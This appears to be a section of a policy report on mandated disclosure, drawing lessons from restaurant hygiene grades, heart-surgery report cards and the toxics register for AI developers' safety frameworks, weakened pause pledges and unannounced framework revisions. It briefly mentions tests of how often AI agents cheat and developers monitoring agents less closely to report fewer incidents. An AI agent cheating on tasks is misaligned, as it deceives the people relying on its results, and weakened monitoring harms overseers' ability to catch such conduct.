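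Warnings also work better when people can easily act on their doubts. Kim and colleagues put a source one click away, but most people still didn't use it. The people warned that their chatbot might be flattering them had no second opinion to consult. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the chatbot, for example by training it to ask questions or present the other person's side of the argument.

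This explanation does not fit every result. The reminder in Bo and colleagues' experiment was the same under every answer but still helped people with the logic questions, perhaps by prompting them to reread the question. Uncertainty marked on individual words was specific to each answer and made people agree more. The experiments also differed in topics, models and tasks, so comparing a banner, a source link and a stated doubt directly would require testing all three on the same questions in one experiment.

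Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions in which little was at stake. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the largest possible bonus for correct answers was 26 cents. Someone asking a model about chest pain has a much better reason to check the answer, but may also badly want to believe a reassuring one. Many of the experiments also used GPT-4o or answers prepared in advance, and users of newer models may check less because they see fewer mistakes.

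None of these experiments gave customers or officials a real system card and tracked their decisions. A developer could do this cheaply by sending all new business customers the usual system card and a randomly chosen half of them a one-page summary of the model's main failures as well. It could then compare how many customers in each group added safeguards before launching a product.

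## Does publication change what companies do?

To measure how publication affects companies, researchers need to compare those that had to publish with similar ones that did not. That is difficult with a dozen or so AI developers, but economists have done it for restaurants, hospitals and factories.

### Restaurants, heart surgeons and factories

Los Angeles County decided to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows a month after a television report showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The quick decision left restaurants little time to prepare, which helped economists study the effect of the grades. Most accounts of the grades rely on Jin and Leslie's 2003 study, *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, which compared inspection scores, revenues and hospital admissions before and after January 1998. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their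 first grade served as a comparison group for revenue.

Before restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average inspection score rose by 4.4 points out of 100, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

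Part of the rise in scores was probably due to lenient grading. An A required 90 points, and after grading began, a suspiciously large number of restaurants scored exactly 90. According to the Transparency Policy Project, later research found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

The illness result made the grades famous. Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted them. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found the result cited in 61% of the policy debates they identified. But when they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory reports, the result did not hold. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently because of contamination at a single egg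 ranch, and illness fell across the region as the outbreak ended. Between 1994 and 1999, reported salmonella fell from 25.2 to 11.8 cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles, and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found about the same "effect".

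In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original comparison with the rest of California. They accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the decline elsewhere in Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Their original finding would then hold only if the grades had prevented about as much illness in Orange County, where restaurants had no grades to display, as in Los Angeles. The outbreak is a much simpler explanation for the similar declines.

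Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the grades probably did change where people ate and give restaurants a reason to be cleaner. But there is no longer good evidence that the grades prevented illness. This weakens the standard example of the action cycle at its last step, where the company's response is supposed to make people safer.

Report cards on heart surgery seem to have done harm, at least at first. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish deaths after coronary bypass surgery for each hospital and later for each surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. It included everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on would not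 affect which patients were compared.

The report cards had one clear benefit. Teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, treated a larger share of the sicker patients, according to NBER's summary of the findings, *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. But surgeons shifted operations from sicker patients to healthier ones. Overall, treatment became more expensive and patients did worse, especially the sickest. Dranove and colleagues also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

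Published death rates can improve while more patients die. In an invented example, 1,000 patients need surgery and 200 of them are severely ill. With surgery, 2% of the ordinary patients and 15% of the severely ill die. Without it, 30% of the severely ill die. If surgeons operate on everyone, 46 patients die and the published death rate is 4.6%. If they turn away the severely ill, the published rate falls to 2%, but 76 patients die. The states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows things that the formula leaves out. Earlier studies covered only people who had the operation, and some reported dramatic improvements.

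Factories are a closer parallel to AI developers because they measure their own pollution. Since 1987 American manufacturers have had to report their releases of listed chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the US Environmental Protection Agency called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment.

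Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, gives publication much less of the credit for the fall in toxic releases. Nobody tracked these releases before 1987, so we can't simply compare levels before and after publication began. Bui found that oil refineries' toxic releases fell when they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which the government regulated directly. Much of the improvement was therefore a by-product of conventional rules. Earlier studies had found that polluters' share prices dropped when the data came out, but they had not allowed for every company's data coming out on the same day. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices.

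Bui thinks that if the register did change companies' behaviour, it most likely did so through state and local governments that used the data to write stricter rules. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that state governments' efforts to spread the data reduced the pounds of chemicals released but had little effect on health risks. One possible reason is that weight is a poor measure of danger. Cutting 1,000 pounds of a mild chemical improves a factory's total far more than cutting ten pounds of a very poisonous one.

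### When disclosure works

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure is generally a "spectacular failure". They say that people face far more disclosures than they could ever read, and that many of the decisions involved are too complicated for a document to help much. In their view, legislators keep requiring more because disclosure costs the government little and few people object to it. Ho and colleagues note that even these critics once treated the Los Angeles grades as a success.

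One reply, from Fung, Graham and Weil's work, is that disclosure can succeed if it is simple and reaches people when they are making a decision. Their model case was Los Angeles, so this reply is now weaker, although the revenue figures still suggest that diners paid attention. A better reply is that the reader does not have to be a consumer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is convincing for a permanent banner in a chat window, but much less relevant to a risk report that a regulator's staff are paid to read.

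| | Restaurant grades | Surgery report cards | Toxics register | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the measure clear? | Yes, a letter | Partly, because some patients are much sicker than others | Yes, but weight ignores toxicity | Rarely |
| Can the people at risk choose something else? | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely | Users often can, bystanders can't |
| Who measures? | County inspectors | The state, from clinical data | The factory | Mostly the developer |
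| What can improve the figure but not safety? | A lenient inspector | Turning away very sick patients | Cutting heavy but mild chemicals | Tuning to known tests, or looking less hard for incidents |

Language models come closest to the restaurant case when a business compares products using a third party's test, such as one that measures how often each agent cheats. The customer can understand the result, buy from someone else, and trust that the developer did not score its own product. None of these conditions reliably holds for catastrophic risks.

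If readers judge a developer by how many incidents it reports, it can improve its record by monitoring its agents less closely, much as a surgeon can by avoiding difficult patients. Leslie gave a similar warning about his own results in an interview with Stanford GSB (2005). He thought a grade would work less well for health insurers than for restaurants, because customers want different things from an insurer and insurers might chase the grade even where its criteria were poor.

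### What the Transparency Index changed

AI developers responded most visibly in 2024, when researchers at the Foundation Model Transparency Index first asked them to write reports. The developers revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs, Writer and Aleph Alpha earned about half their points from new information. Wan and colleagues also report that multiple companies disclosed for the first time the computation and hardware behind their main models, and that companies developed internal processes for preparing the reports.

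The Index clearly prompted these companies to publish the information when they did. They may soon have published it anyway, since legislators were writing disclosure rules and business customers had their own reasons to ask for details. There was no comparison group like the restaurants that had not yet received a grade. The companies also chose to take part, so they may already have been more willing to disclose.

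The steep falls in Meta's and Mistral's scores in 2025 are also hard to interpret, because the questions had become harder and Mistral did not write its own report the second time. AI21 Labs is better evidence that disclosure can be temporary. In 2024 it reported the computation (6 × 10²³ operations) and energy used in training and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it reported none of them.

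Researchers could learn more by comparing facts that the Index covers with similar facts that it does not. If developers stopped publishing a fact soon after the Index dropped the question about it, the Index was probably their reason for publishing it. The 2025 edition replaced more than half the questions, so this comparison should be possible.

Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored between 31 and 46. A restaurant with an A for hygiene could expect almost 6% more revenue, but nobody has shown that a developer wins customers by scoring 90 instead of 40.

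Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's safety index was already affecting discussions inside companies. As evidence, he said more than half of them answered the latest survey, after showing little or no interest at first. That shows the companies care about their grades, but they could do so without working more safely.

### How a published promise can put pressure on a company

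A safety framework might change a company's conduct even if no outsider reads it closely, because staff can point to the promise when managers are tempted to skip a safeguard to meet a deadline. Anthropic (2026) says this happened with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023. To meet the policy's standard for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025.

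Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging its competitors to publish similar frameworks. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic. Anthropic adds that the principles behind these policies helped inform the laws that now require such documents.

This is a company's assessment of its own policy, and no one can know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. A developer has other reasons to stop its product from helping people make weapons, and the British government had set out in 2023 what safety frameworks should contain. But Anthropic specifies which safeguard followed from which promise, and it admits that other parts of the plan failed. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but this mostly didn't happen.

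### Weakened pledges to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Its reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The companies have retreated from their safety commitments to different degrees. Zhu (2026) quotes the old and new wording in *Silent Revision*, a study of how safety frameworks change. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's existing security. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay development as needed only while it has a clear lead over its competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection.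 Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose.

In April 2026, Meta changed its response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds because staff already had to reduce the risk to a moderate level under the old version, and the new version forbids release without strong evidence that the safeguards have reduced it to that level.

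Anthropic gave three reasons for its change. First, its test results had become inconclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND judged the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

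Competition was a large part of the reasoning. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns. A pause by one developer does little good if the others carry on, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep.

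*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change by pointing out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the original pledge was much weaker than many readers had assumed.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update to the policy so far. In return for giving up part of its promise to stop, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, requires outside review in some circumstances, and sets public goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The policy therefore depends more heavily on somebody reading what Anthropic publishes and being able to act on it.

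### Changes that companies did not announce

Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its pledge to pause. To find out how often companies change a commitment without telling readers, Zhu collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and compared the changes with each company's own account, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

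A change counted as material if it affected what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but renumbering a section did not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn about the change.

| What the account told readers | Material changes |
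|---|---|
| The commitment changed, and in which direction | 140 |
| Something changed in this area, but not how | 134 |
| Nothing about the change | 118 |
| Total | 392 |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts vague announcements as silent, and the lenient version does not:

Strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

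These figures leave out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would make the strict rate 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to at least every 12 months, but described the change only vaguely, as "adjusting the update cadence", in its list of changes. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates", with no figure, yet the company described its definitions as "sharpened" when it announced the update. OpenAI dropped a commitment to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing, but did not mention this in its list of 12 changes. A weaker clause lets the company decide whether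 to use outside testers.

Companies sometimes change a document without giving it a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a text that no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones available. Meta labelled both texts version 1.1.

### Did the commitments become weaker?

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48% of all changes. Neither percentage measures how much safer or less safe a framework became, because every change counts equally, whether it removes a promise to pause training or makes a meeting less frequent.

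Companies were also vaguer about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one, though they mentioned both about equally often. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write these accounts may simply be more interested in what they have added.

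The exact rates are uncertain because Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the first coding and Zhu alone decided the final codes. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample of 45. When three more runs of the same model differed from many of the results, Zhu re-examined 249 rows and later revised some of them again. These corrections reduced the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%.

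Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They almost always agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material, but often disagreed about whether a company had announced it clearly or only vaguely. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%. The finding that companies leave many changes unclear is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage. An independent human coder would still be useful, particularly because two revisions by Anthropic, which makes Claude, account for 42% of the changes in the main calculation.

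### A duty to list every change

California already requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for a changelog that explains how and why a framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy both with a general description. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but they show no sign of improvement.

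Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and state its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. Microsoft's entry might then have read: "We will review this framework at least every 12 months instead of every six." The list would take little effort to write, since the people revising the framework must decide on each change anyway.

Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of many of its revisions, showing every insertion and deletion. Zhu checked one and found that it marked all five material changes, while the two accompanying written summaries left two of the five unclear. But Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy for version 3.0, its largest revision, which made 86 material changes. A marked-up copy also doesn't separate important changes from trivial ones, and after a thorough rewrite almost everything would be marked, so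 a list of the material changes would be more useful.

Readers also need the old text to verify what changed. Anthropic's separate compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can now check the list against them.

A complete list would let customers, journalists and officials object to a weakened promise while the change was still new, though it would not stop a developer from making the change. It would also help auditors, who might otherwise check a company against its current promises without realising that earlier ones were stricter. The EU's AI Office could start a list without a new law, because developers that signed the Code must send it each update within five business days. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to require one through its power to write rules.
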